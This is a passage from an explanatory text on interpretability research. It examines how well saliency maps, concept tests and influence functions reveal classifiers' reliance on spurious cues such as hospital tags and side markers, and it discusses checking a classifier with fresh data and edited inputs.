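To study the engineer's problem, Adebayo and colleagues planted cues in three collections: X-rays of children's hands in five stages of development, X-rays of knees with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cue was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it always went with a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag went with the pre-puberty class.

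They confirmed that a network relied on a cue with a spurious score. Take images without the cue that the network does not assign to the cue's class $j$, add the cue $c$, and count how many move into that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\big[f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big],$$

where $f(x)$ here means the predicted class. If adding the tag moves 180 of 200 such X-rays into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network spurious if its score for a cue was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. A real network could easily fall between these thresholds. The flaws in this experiment were therefore unusually strong, and weaker ones are probably harder to detect.

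They then compared saliency maps using SSIM, the similarity index from the randomization tests, in three ways:

- **Known cue.** Compare the spurious network's map for an image with the cue to an ideal map that highlights only the cue. High similarity is good.
- **Unknown cue**, which they call the cause-for-concern measure. Compare the two networks' maps for the same image without the cue. High similarity is bad, because the spurious network's map then looks normal.
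- **False alarm.** Compare the two networks' maps for an image with the cue. High similarity is bad, because the normal network then looks as suspicious as the spurious one.

These are the average results for the hand X-rays:

| Measure | Cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known cue | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
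| Unknown cue | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Unknown cue | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. By that standard, the maps highlighted the tag fairly well but hardly reflected the blur, even though the networks relied on both. Results for the stripes resembled those for the tag.

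Guided backpropagation highlighted the known tag best, but its maps also differed least between the two networks. When the researchers compared the normal network's maps of tagged X-rays with the ideal map for the spurious network, every method scored above 0.4. The maps therefore somewhat emphasized the tag even when the network did not rely on it, as Clark and colleagues later found with watermarks on images of cats and dogs.

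The researchers conclude that attributions don't reveal an unknown tag. This is clear enough for guided backpropagation, but the other methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39, which counts as weak similarity, so their maps of untagged X-rays did differ between the two networks. However, maps from two normal networks trained from different random starting points might differ just as much, especially since gradient maps are noisy, and the researchers don't report that comparison. The engineer also has only one network, so she cannot see the difference.

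### Concepts and training examples

The same study tested two kinds of explanation that are not attributions. One of them, TCAV, measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user chooses. The user supplies images that contain the concept, and a program fits a linear classifier that uses the network's internal activations to separate these images from others. The program then measures how the class score changes as the activations move in the direction of the concept.

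When the researchers tested for each flaw directly, TCAV revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes but detected the blur poorly. When they tested only parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist, the scores did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks, so an engineer who did not think to test for the tag would see nothing wrong. The researchers also tried cutting images into segments automatically and using those as concepts. This isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

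Influence functions instead rank the training images by how much each one affects the network's error on a given test image. If the network relied on a cue, the top-ranked training images for test images with that cue contained it more often, including when the cue was the blur. But to discover the cue this way, someone has to pick a test image that contains it and then notice what the top-ranked training images have in common. The top-ranked images also came more often from the test image's own class. Researchers usually take that as a good sign, so it might make the spurious network look better.

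### Two hundred people judge the networks

Adebayo and colleagues next asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers by how likely they were to recommend each one for deployment, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups and warned only one of them about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

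| What participants saw | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw only the predictions did not detect the spurious classifier, even when they had been warned. Explanations made people more cautious. Among participants who had no warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of the spurious classifier from 4 to 3, and the paper reports these results as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so these participants were undecided about a classifier they should have rejected. Those who saw influential training images also gave the normal classifier a 3, which suggests that they had become more doubtful in general and had not detected the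 flaw.

With a warning, only the TCAV group's median fell below the middle of the scale. One possible reason is that TCAV gives a cue a name and a score, while viewers of a saliency map have to work out what the highlights mean. The SmoothGrad result is more worrying, because that group's median was still 3 even though its members knew there might be a spurious cue and had the kind of maps that highlighted the tag in the measurements.

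Looking for spurious features on request is a different task from noticing them unprompted. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), for example, computer science graduate students marked which of an image classifier's concepts were spurious, knowing from the start that some might be.

### Differences that only a program can see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that similarity measures miss much of the information in explanations, because two maps can look alike overall and still differ in a small but regular way. The researchers therefore trained a detector, a classifier that guesses from an explanation whether the explained network relies on the cue. The detector's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and random guessing would give 0.5.

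The researchers used images of simple computer-generated shapes from the dSprites and 3dshapes collections and planted a cue in them (a small square, a stripe, or image-wide noise). For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each.

The score has a basis in information theory. If the detector made the best possible use of the explanations, its average loss in bits would be

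$$\ell = 1 - D_{\text{JS}},$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the explanations of the two kinds of network. Jain and Wallace used the same quantity to compare attention weights, but here its maximum is 1 because the unit is bits. The detectors were rarely good enough for this equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

The table gives their results for integrated gradients. The middle column covers only pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to a class not associated with it.

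| Collection and cue | Detector accuracy, all pictures | Detector accuracy, other classes without the cue | Similarity by the unknown-cue measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

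On 3dshapes, the maps from the two kinds of network were very similar by SSIM, yet the detector almost always told them apart, even for pictures with no cue in them. Detectors that used influential training images or concepts also did better than chance, with accuracies between 0.57 and 0.89.

Cardozo and colleagues also tested artificial maps. Detector accuracy on maps of pure noise was 0.51, as expected. But the unknown-cue measure was 0.996 for these maps and 0.991 for ideal maps, so it could not distinguish a useless method from a perfect one. The high value for noise is odd, since independent noise normally has an SSIM near 0. The reason may be that SSIM contains small constants that dominate when maps have little contrast.

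This is a good argument against relying on SSIM, but it does not help the engineer much. The detector learned from explanations of 140 networks, each labeled with the correct answer. She has only one network, and it has no label. To train a detector, she would have to plant the cue in other networks, so she would have to know about it already. Each detector was also tested only on the cue it had trained on, so the cue was "unknown" only in a rather limited sense.

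The detector can also use differences too small for people to see. Suppose one patch of the map has an average brightness of 0.50 in normal networks and 0.52 in spurious ones, with a standard deviation of 0.005 in both. A program that uses a threshold of 0.51 will be right about 98% of the time, while a person will see two nearly identical grey patches. Even a person who could see the difference would have no reason to think the brighter patch meant that the network relied on a stripe. Cardozo and colleagues accept that people often cannot perceive this information, and call for methods that extract it.

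### Wrong predictions are easier to notice

An earlier study by the same group was somewhat more encouraging about saliency maps. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, with the classifier's predictions and saliency maps, and rated the classifier on the same five-point scale. Some classifiers relied on the background, while others had different faults, such as wrong labels in the training data.

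| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

When the classifier relied on the background, most participants said that the map did not highlight what they had expected. So the maps seem to have helped many of them notice a problem, at least with gradients and SmoothGrad. The paper's summary, that people failed to identify defective models using attributions, is a little too negative given this result. Still, some participants recommended the classifier anyway, and a background is a much larger cue than a hospital tag.

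For the other faults, participants relied mostly on the predictions. They could see that the classifier had named the wrong breed, so they hardly needed a map. Checking predictions is sensible, but it can't reveal that a classifier relies on a cue if every picture contains that cue.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) reports a similar reliance on predictions when the classifier labels text. Each participant classified 15 tweets as offensive or not, then saw the same tweets again with a classifier's verdicts. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants also saw four words highlighted in each tweet, either the most decisive words or random ones. After the researchers discarded incomplete and inattentive responses, 286 participants remained.

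Accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did. With the 76% accurate classifier, random highlights lowered trust and faithful ones did not, so people did react to the quality of an explanation. With the 97% accurate classifier, both kinds lowered trust. Faithful highlights did not make people trust the worst classifier, which is reassuring, but people can easily tell that a classifier is bad when it is wrong 97% of the time. Papenmeier and colleagues also found that people's reported trust did not match their behaviour, which they measured by whether people switched to the classifier's answer when it was wrong. Ratings like those in the dog-breed studies may therefore be an imperfect guide to what people would do.

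### When explanations helped

The best evidence that explanations can teach people something new comes from a study that was not about trust. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output. They reasoned that someone who understands the classifier's rule should be able to apply it to new pictures. If the classifier calls every animal on snow a wolf, a person who has worked this out will predict "wolf" for a husky on snow.

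The study had 1,150 participants. Each person saw five pictures with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. The person then predicted the classifier's output for seven new pictures without maps. Each person repeated this process for a total of three rounds. One group saw no maps, and another saw maps that were unrelated to the classifier and highlighted visually conspicuous regions. The second comparison matters because any colourful map might make people pay more attention.

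The researchers used three tasks: wolves and huskies, with a classifier that relied on the background; two families of leaves that laypeople find hard to tell apart; and two species of fox that a standard ImageNet classifier often confuses. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for some of the methods, averaged over the three rounds. Figures in bold are significantly higher than the result with no map.

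| Map shown during training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | **84.8** | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0** | **85.0** | 55.6 |
| GradCAM | **82.5** | 82.6 | 53.7 |

On wolves and huskies, GradCAM maps raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points. Nobody had told the participants about the background, so they discovered the flaw themselves. This is stronger evidence than the original wolf-and-husky study provided, because one group saw the pictures with maps and a different group saw them without. The leaves result shows that maps can also help people learn a rule they could not have guessed.

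The wolf task was still easier than an audit, because the classifier had misclassified half of the pictures participants saw. The researchers chose this mix so that people could not succeed just by recognising the animal, but as in the original study, the errors were clues that an auditor would rarely have.

No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a saliency map shows which regions of an image the classifier uses, but not which features of those regions. If the map highlights the ears of both species, a viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier uses their shape, size or colour. They found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Since this comparison involved only three tasks, the explanation is plausible but not settled.

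Deletion tests did not predict which methods would be useful. If anything, methods with better deletion scores helped people slightly less, so someone choosing a method for human reviewers should not rely on deletion scores alone. This doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because deletion scores are an unreliable measure of it.

### Expertise and irrelevant detail

Experts might do better, since they know which features matter. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, studied this with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. Participants decided whether to recommend imaginary classifiers, all described as 97% accurate. Each explanation consisted of a picture with a highlighted region and a faithfulness score that was either very low or very high. The score represented how often the explanation's simple approximation of the classifier gave nearly the same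 output as the classifier on slightly altered inputs.

The doctors were the experts on chest X-rays. For another task, the researchers taught the students to tell male from female butterflies, which made the students the experts and the doctors the laypeople. In both tasks, experts based their trust on whether the highlights agreed with what they knew, and largely disregarded the faithfulness score. Laypeople tended to rely on the score, although not all of those results were significant. The lay groups may have been small, because participants counted as laypeople in this analysis only if they misclassified all four pictures in a task, which someone guessing would do one time in sixteen.

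So a doctor who sees the affected part of the lung highlighted may approve a classifier even when the explanation has a faithfulness score of 0.05, a sign that the explanation doesn't describe the classifier.

Accurate information can mislead people too. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (July 2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani reported an experiment with a model that supposedly predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, which sounds impressive, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

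The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates. One group saw each candidate's profile, the model's decision and a note on where the model came from. Another also saw accuracy figures. The last group saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate's features with other people's and short profiles of three similar candidates. All of the added information was correct, and none of it revealed how the model worked.

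People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They also accepted 89.3% of its errors, compared with 75.3%. Their average trust rating was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those who saw the least. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 reported problems with race or gender in the predictions, more than in any other group, but nobody in the study correctly worked out the rule.

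Correll and colleagues deliberately kept these displays free of feature importance scores, which would have shown the model's reliance on race and gender. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a faithful attribution would have exposed that reliance. It does show that extra detail can raise trust and draw attention away from a flaw that some people would otherwise notice. Satisfaction also rose with the amount of detail, so asking users whether they like an explanation is a poor way to test it.

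### How many explanations to inspect

Even a perfect reviewer can miss a flaw that happens not to appear in the explanations she reads. Suppose that she draws $n$ inputs at random, that the flaw is visible in a share $p$ of all explanations, and that she notices it whenever it is visible. The probability that she sees no flaw is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest share that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

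$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 60 explanations, the limit is 4.9%, so the flaw could still affect almost 5,000 of 100,000 predictions. If the reviewer has only a 50% chance of noticing the flaw each time it is visible, independently of the other times, the limit doubles.

| Explanations read, all without a visible flaw | Possible share if she notices every flaw | Possible share if she notices half |
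|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The last column is probably optimistic, because a reviewer's chances of noticing the cue are unlikely to be independent from one map to the next. A reviewer who thinks a hospital tag is harmless will think so every time she sees it. And if the maps don't show the cue at all, as with the blurred backgrounds, she won't find it however many she reads.

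Reading more explanations also produces more false alarms. If 5% of a sound classifier's maps look suspicious, the chance that at least one of 60 does is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. The reviewer needs some other way to check her suspicions, or she will reject nearly every classifier.

The formula assumes a random draw, so it does not apply to explanations chosen by SP-LIME. It also applies only to the population the reviewer sampled from. A reviewer who reads 60 maps would probably miss a tag that appears on one in a hundred held-out X-rays, but that tag might be on every X-ray at the hospital that uses the classifier.

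## Testing the model and its explanation on fresh data

A reviewer can check a suspicion by using the explanation to predict how the classifier will behave on examples she has not looked at yet. Suppose a saliency map highlights the snow behind a wolf. If the classifier relies on snow in general, it should mistake huskies for wolves more often when the huskies stand on snow. She can test this by collecting photographs of huskies with and without snow and comparing the error rates.

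### Huskies with and without snow

Say she collects 50 photographs of huskies on snow and 50 of huskies elsewhere. The classifier labels 30 of the huskies on snow "wolf", but only 5 of the others. The usual test divides the difference between the two proportions by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{0.60 - 0.10}{\sqrt{0.35 \times 0.65 \times \left(\frac{1}{50} + \frac{1}{50}\right)}} \approx 5.2,$$

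where 0.35 is the share of all 100 huskies that the classifier called wolves. If snow made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than once in a million tries.

The photographs have to be new, and she has to make the prediction before she looks at them. If she tested twenty cues that have no effect on the classifier on the same pictures, each at the 5% significance level, she would have a 64% chance of "confirming" at least one.

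If the counts had been 6 and 5, she would know that something was wrong with her inference, but she would not know what. The map might have been unfaithful, or the classifier might have used the snow for that one wolf but not for huskies.

Even the clear result doesn't establish what causes the errors, because snow often appears with winter light, thick coats and sled harnesses. Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier responded to any light background at the bottom of the picture. She could test for this with photographs of huskies on pale sand. If the classifier calls those wolves too, the cue is probably brightness. But she can only rule out alternatives that she thinks of and can find photographs for. This uncertainty matters for repairing the classifier, but the result is already enough to reject it for use in a snowy region.

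### Scoring a rule

Some explanations are rules instead of lists of scores. In 2018, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed explaining a prediction with what they called an anchor, a condition that nearly guarantees the prediction whatever the rest of the input is like. "There is snow at the bottom of the picture" might be an anchor for "wolf". Write $A(z) = 1$ if an input $z$ meets the condition, and let $f$ be the predicted class and $x$ the input being explained. Two numbers describe the rule:

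$$\text{precision} = \Pr\big[f(z) = f(x) \,\big|\, A(z) = 1\big], \qquad \text{coverage} = \Pr\big[A(z) = 1\big].$$

The method uses altered copies of $x$ to search for a rule with high coverage among those whose precision exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95. Anyone can then score the rule on fresh examples. If 60 of 200 new photographs have snow at the bottom and the classifier labels 54 of those "wolf", the rule "if there is snow at the bottom, the classifier predicts wolf" has a precision of 0.90 and a coverage of 0.30.

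Precision measures how often a rule agrees with the classifier, not with the animal in the picture, so a rule can be very precise even when the classifier is very inaccurate. Precision also needs to be compared with the base rate. If the classifier labels 88% of all pictures "wolf", a rule for "wolf" with a precision of 0.90 is only 0.02 above the base rate.

The rule "snow, therefore wolf" has a precision of only 0.60 on the 50 huskies in snow. So the classifier relies on snow, but snow alone does not determine its prediction. The highlighted patch on the saliency map was compatible with both possibilities, and counting the predictions distinguished them.

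The choice of test pictures matters as much as their number. If nearly every snowy picture contains a wolf, the rule will have high precision even for a classifier that ignores snow and recognises wolves perfectly. To learn anything from the score, the reviewer needs enough snowy pictures without wolves.

### Shifted test sets and the worst group

A shifted test set provides such pictures. Its examples may come from another source, like the web pages on which Ribeiro and colleagues tested their newsgroup classifiers, or someone may select them so that the cue is equally common in every class. Selecting them this way requires knowing the cue. Using data from another source doesn't, but those data usually differ from the training data in many ways, so a fall in accuracy is not enough to identify its cause.

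If the cue is known, one can split the test set into groups by class and cue and report the lowest accuracy among them:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \Pr\big[f(x) = y \,\big|\, x \text{ in group } g\big],$$

where $y$ is the correct class. Here is an invented held-out set of 1,000 pictures that includes the same kinds of huskies as before.

| Group | Pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves on snow | 475 | 95% |
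| Huskies elsewhere | 475 | 90% |
| Wolves elsewhere | 25 | 50% |
| Huskies on snow | 25 | 40% |

The classifier's overall accuracy is 90%, but its worst-group accuracy is 40%. On a test set with equal numbers from each group, it would get 69% right.

The groups that matter most are usually the smallest, so their accuracy is measured least precisely. With 10 correct answers out of 25, the true accuracy for huskies on snow could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%. Reporting the lowest group accuracy also biases the result downward, because a group can score lowest by chance. If all four groups had a true accuracy of 80% and the test set contained ten pictures of each, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 67%. Small groups also caused problems when Delzer and Bender compared methods for correcting spurious cues. They left the cue in the tuning data, as would happen in practice,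 and so few examples went against it that they could not reliably choose between models and settings.

### Classifying silence

Another test, which needs no second source of data, gives a classifier only the part of the input that should contain no evidence and checks whether it still does well. Speech recordings suit this test because they contain silence. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues that detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of recordings in the Pitt corpus, a standard collection.

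Jouaiti and Ma looked for the same problem in five other collections. They used a program to detect speech, then joined the rest of each file into one silent recording. They trained separate classifiers on the full recordings, on the first second of each, and on the silence, and tested them all on speakers who were not in the training data. The table gives the results with wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech network that turns audio into numerical features. The score is a weighted F1, where 1 is perfect. Everyone in the UCLASS collection stutters, so the task there was to identify where each recording was made.

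| Collection | Task | Full recording | First second | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of the speech muscles) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Classifiers did as well on silence as on the full recording in three of the five. The UCLASS result suggests that this is because silence contains much information about the room or the equipment. If patients and healthy speakers were recorded in different rooms, a classifier could tell them apart by the room.

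The medical results are less solid than they look. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a test set of one fifth contains three. In DAIC-WOZ, 209 of 275 participants were not depressed, and labelling everyone as not depressed would score about 0.66 on a similar mix. The score of 0.74, with or without speech, is not far above that. For MDVR-KCL, silence was useless in this comparison but scored 0.87 with different features and noise reduction. The silence may also contain some speech, because a speech-detection program could miss speech that is faint or slurred.

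A more general limit is that these classifiers were trained on silence, so their success shows that the data contain a cue but not that a classifier trained on full recordings uses it. The remove-and-retrain test has the same weakness. Jouaiti and Ma came closer to testing this by training classifiers on the first second of each recording and testing them on full recordings. The scores were broadly similar to those after ordinary training. In TORGO and DAIC-WOZ, about 85% of the recordings have no speech in their first second. They claim only that much of the predictive information lies outside the speech, and they do not identify its source.

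They did try to identify it for TORGO using SHAP values, which ranked features related to loudness highest. Loudness was a plausible cue because it depends on how far the speaker sits from the microphone. But after they adjusted all the recordings to the same volume, the classifier trained on silence still scored 0.92.

Another test is to hide the part of the input that the classifier should rely on. Jouaiti and Ma cite work by Haynes and colleagues, who covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some COVID-19 classifiers performed as well as before.

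### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks and examined them with outside data, attributions and altered images.

They suspected the data. The published networks had mostly learned from X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also distinguished the classes. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this with 112,120 X-rays from a single hospital in the United States, all taken before the disease existed, and 408 from a public collection that volunteers had assembled from scientific articles and websites. They also built a second dataset that seemed safer, in which both classes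 came from the region of Valencia in Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. DeGrave and colleagues report these AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Training data | Held-out X-rays from the same dataset | X-rays from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| United States and online sources | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The networks showed no problems on held-out data. On outside data, they lost at least half of their advantage over guessing, and those trained on the dataset from one region did no better than those trained on the mixture.

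Accuracy can fall for reasons other than a model's reliance on shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several. Simpler models had the same gap, so an overly complicated network was not the cause. Many of the Spanish patients could also have tested positive but had normal-looking lungs, but the gap did not close when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

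To find out what the networks were using, the researchers computed saliency maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, here X-rays without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image, arrows, and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. These letters looked different in the two sources. In one X-ray of a COVID-19 patient, the strongest highlights were in the bottom corners.

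They also trained a generative adversarial network to convert X-rays from one class to the other. The conversion made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a genuine sign of disease, but it also changed the markers and borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the converted images to their new class. This confirms that the classifiers used at least one of the changes, but doesn't show which.

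DeGrave and colleagues also altered X-rays to test specific features. They swapped the side markers between an X-ray of a COVID-19 patient and one of somebody without the disease. For the healthy X-ray, the network's log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, a change in probability from about one in a million to about one half. For the patient's X-ray, the log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37. Swapping the markers had a larger effect than nearly all of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, so pasting in a patch does not by itself explain the change. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of another healthy X-ray, where they tended to be in COVID-19 patients' X-rays, raised the log-odds by about 6.5, although the predicted probability of the disease remained low.

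These tests used individual images, so they show that the markers could have a huge effect but not how often they determined a prediction. The outside data established that the networks were unreliable, the saliency maps suggested reasons, and the altered images confirmed two of those reasons. A reviewer with only the saliency maps could have happened to pick a few that highlighted the lungs and been satisfied with the networks. Janizek made much the same point when the work appeared in a journal, according to the Allen School (2021), the authors' department at the University of Washington. He said that the system might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems become clear only over many.

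### Whether sensible attributions go with better generalization

A reviewer who prefers the classifier with the more sensible explanations assumes that it will do better on other data. The newsgroup experiment supports this assumption, and so do some studies in which researchers used explanations to correct a model.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* reports one of the larger gains, raising worst-group accuracy by up to 26% over the original model. A concept bottleneck model first scores a picture for concepts people can understand, such as "beach", and then classifies it from those scores. An expert marks the concepts that should not matter, and the method removes them. Because the remaining concepts may still carry traces of the removed ones, the method also retrains the model, giving more weight to pictures that go against the spurious pattern, such as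 a waterbird on grass. To set the weights, a second classifier learns to tell real pairings of concepts and classes from pairings with shuffled labels. Pictures that resemble the shuffled pairings get more weight.

Delzer and Bender's comparison supports the same conclusion. The most consistent method they compared was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which uses an explanation method to generate edited training pictures that break the link between the cue and the class.

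In both cases, though, the explanation revealed a cue, and changing the training data produced the improvement. This does not show that a model with sensible attributions will generalize, and the evidence for that claim is much weaker.

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano and colleagues used several methods to train networks to ignore everything outside the regions that experts had outlined as relevant in medical and other images. The networks generalized better to shifted data, but the size of the improvement was not strongly related to how far their attributions had moved towards the outlined regions. The researchers suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not always lie in a particular part of the image.

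Research on COVID-19 provides likely examples of this. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used detectors that each respond to one kind of shortcut. They could separate positive from negative X-rays by sharpness or contrast alone in COVIDx, an early open collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Sharpness, like the staining patterns in cancer images, also affects the relevant region, so the saliency map may look fine. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which something similar may have happened. Their network analyzed only the lungs, and its attributions matched the areas that radiologists considered important, but its results still showed signs of bias from the databases.

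The most detailed evidence comes from text. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, studied a method that trains a classifier to agree with rationales, the words that people consider good reasons for a label. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ penalises wrong predictions, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ penalises attributions that differ from the rationale, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Earlier studies had found that this helps on data from other sources, and had credited the classifier's greater reliance on sensible words.

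Ferreira and colleagues trained a transformer on sentences from film reviews and tested it on four other collections of reviews. They checked how much the classifier relied on the rationales using attribution methods not used in training, including ALTI, which traces each word's influence through all the layers. The agreement scores below are for sentences from the original source, and a random ranking of the words would score 50. The other figures are F1 scores, averaged over 15 training runs.

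| Training | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon | Agreement, top-layer attention | Agreement, ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 | 35.6 | 59.0 |
| Attention in the top layer rewarded for matching rationales | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 | 78.6 | 64.5 |
| Attention across all layers forced to match rationales | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 | 63.2 | 87.9 |

Rewarding the top layer made its attention look far more sensible, and the classifier did slightly better on every outside collection. But according to ALTI, the classifier relied on the rationales only a little more than before, and according to two other methods, no more than before. Training had changed the top layer and left the lower ones mostly unchanged, so better reasons cannot explain much of the improvement in scores. The largest gain, on the Movies collection, is also only about 1.6 standard errors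 and came partly from fewer bad runs.

When Ferreira and colleagues forced the agreement across all layers, the classifier relied more on the rationales, but its scores fell on all four collections. This does not mean that sensible reasons make a classifier fragile. The score on the original source also fell, from 94.4 to 91.1, so the constraint seems to have made the classifier worse in general. A few highlighted words may not be enough to judge a review, and a program had derived the training rationales by a rule of thumb. The reviews also contained no known spurious cue as strong as the photographer's tag. With such a cue, moving the classifier to better evidence might well have helped.

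A nonsensical attribution that holds up when checked is a reason to expect problems on other data. A sensible attribution is weak evidence that the classifier will do well there, because the classifier may be using the right region in the wrong way, or the attribution may describe only the part of the computation that somebody trained to look good.

### What a shifted test set can miss

Testing on data from elsewhere can replace checking the explanations only if the cue behaves differently there. For example, a classifier might follow only a hospital's tag. If the tag agrees with the diagnosis for 95% of patients at the original hospital and 90% at a second one, accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, which looks like the usual drop at a new site. At a third hospital, where the tag is unrelated to the diagnosis, accuracy falls to 50%.

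DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could have used shortcuts that also work on outside data. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back, did so almost as well on the other dataset, with AUROCs of about 0.95 or higher. A COVID-19 classifier could therefore use either as a shortcut if it was correlated with the disease in the training data, and would score well on an outside test set with the same correlation. The patient's position also differed between the classes in a similar way in both datasets. Some of the 0.76 on outside data may therefore have come from shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. They did not measure the exact share, and could not have done so with their outside data, because its two classes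 also came from separate collections that differed in other ways.

An explanation can help the reviewer choose the outside data. If the saliency maps highlight side markers, she can look for a hospital that uses the same markers for every patient. If the classifier relies on a cue that she hasn't noticed and the maps don't show, she can only test on data from several places and hope that the cue changes in one of them.

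## Editing the input to test what the explanation claims

To test whether a classifier relies on snow, a reviewer can take a photograph of a husky that it labels a wolf and replace the snow with grass, leaving the dog unchanged. If the label changes to "husky", the dog can't be the reason, since it is identical in both versions. Comparing different photographs can't isolate the effect of the snow, because huskies photographed on snow differ from other huskies in more than the background.

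Several experiments described earlier used this kind of test. Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the photographer's tag, DeGrave and colleagues swapped side markers between chest X-rays, and the spurious score measures how many predictions change when a planted cue appears. The impossibility theorem for attributions does not limit such tests.

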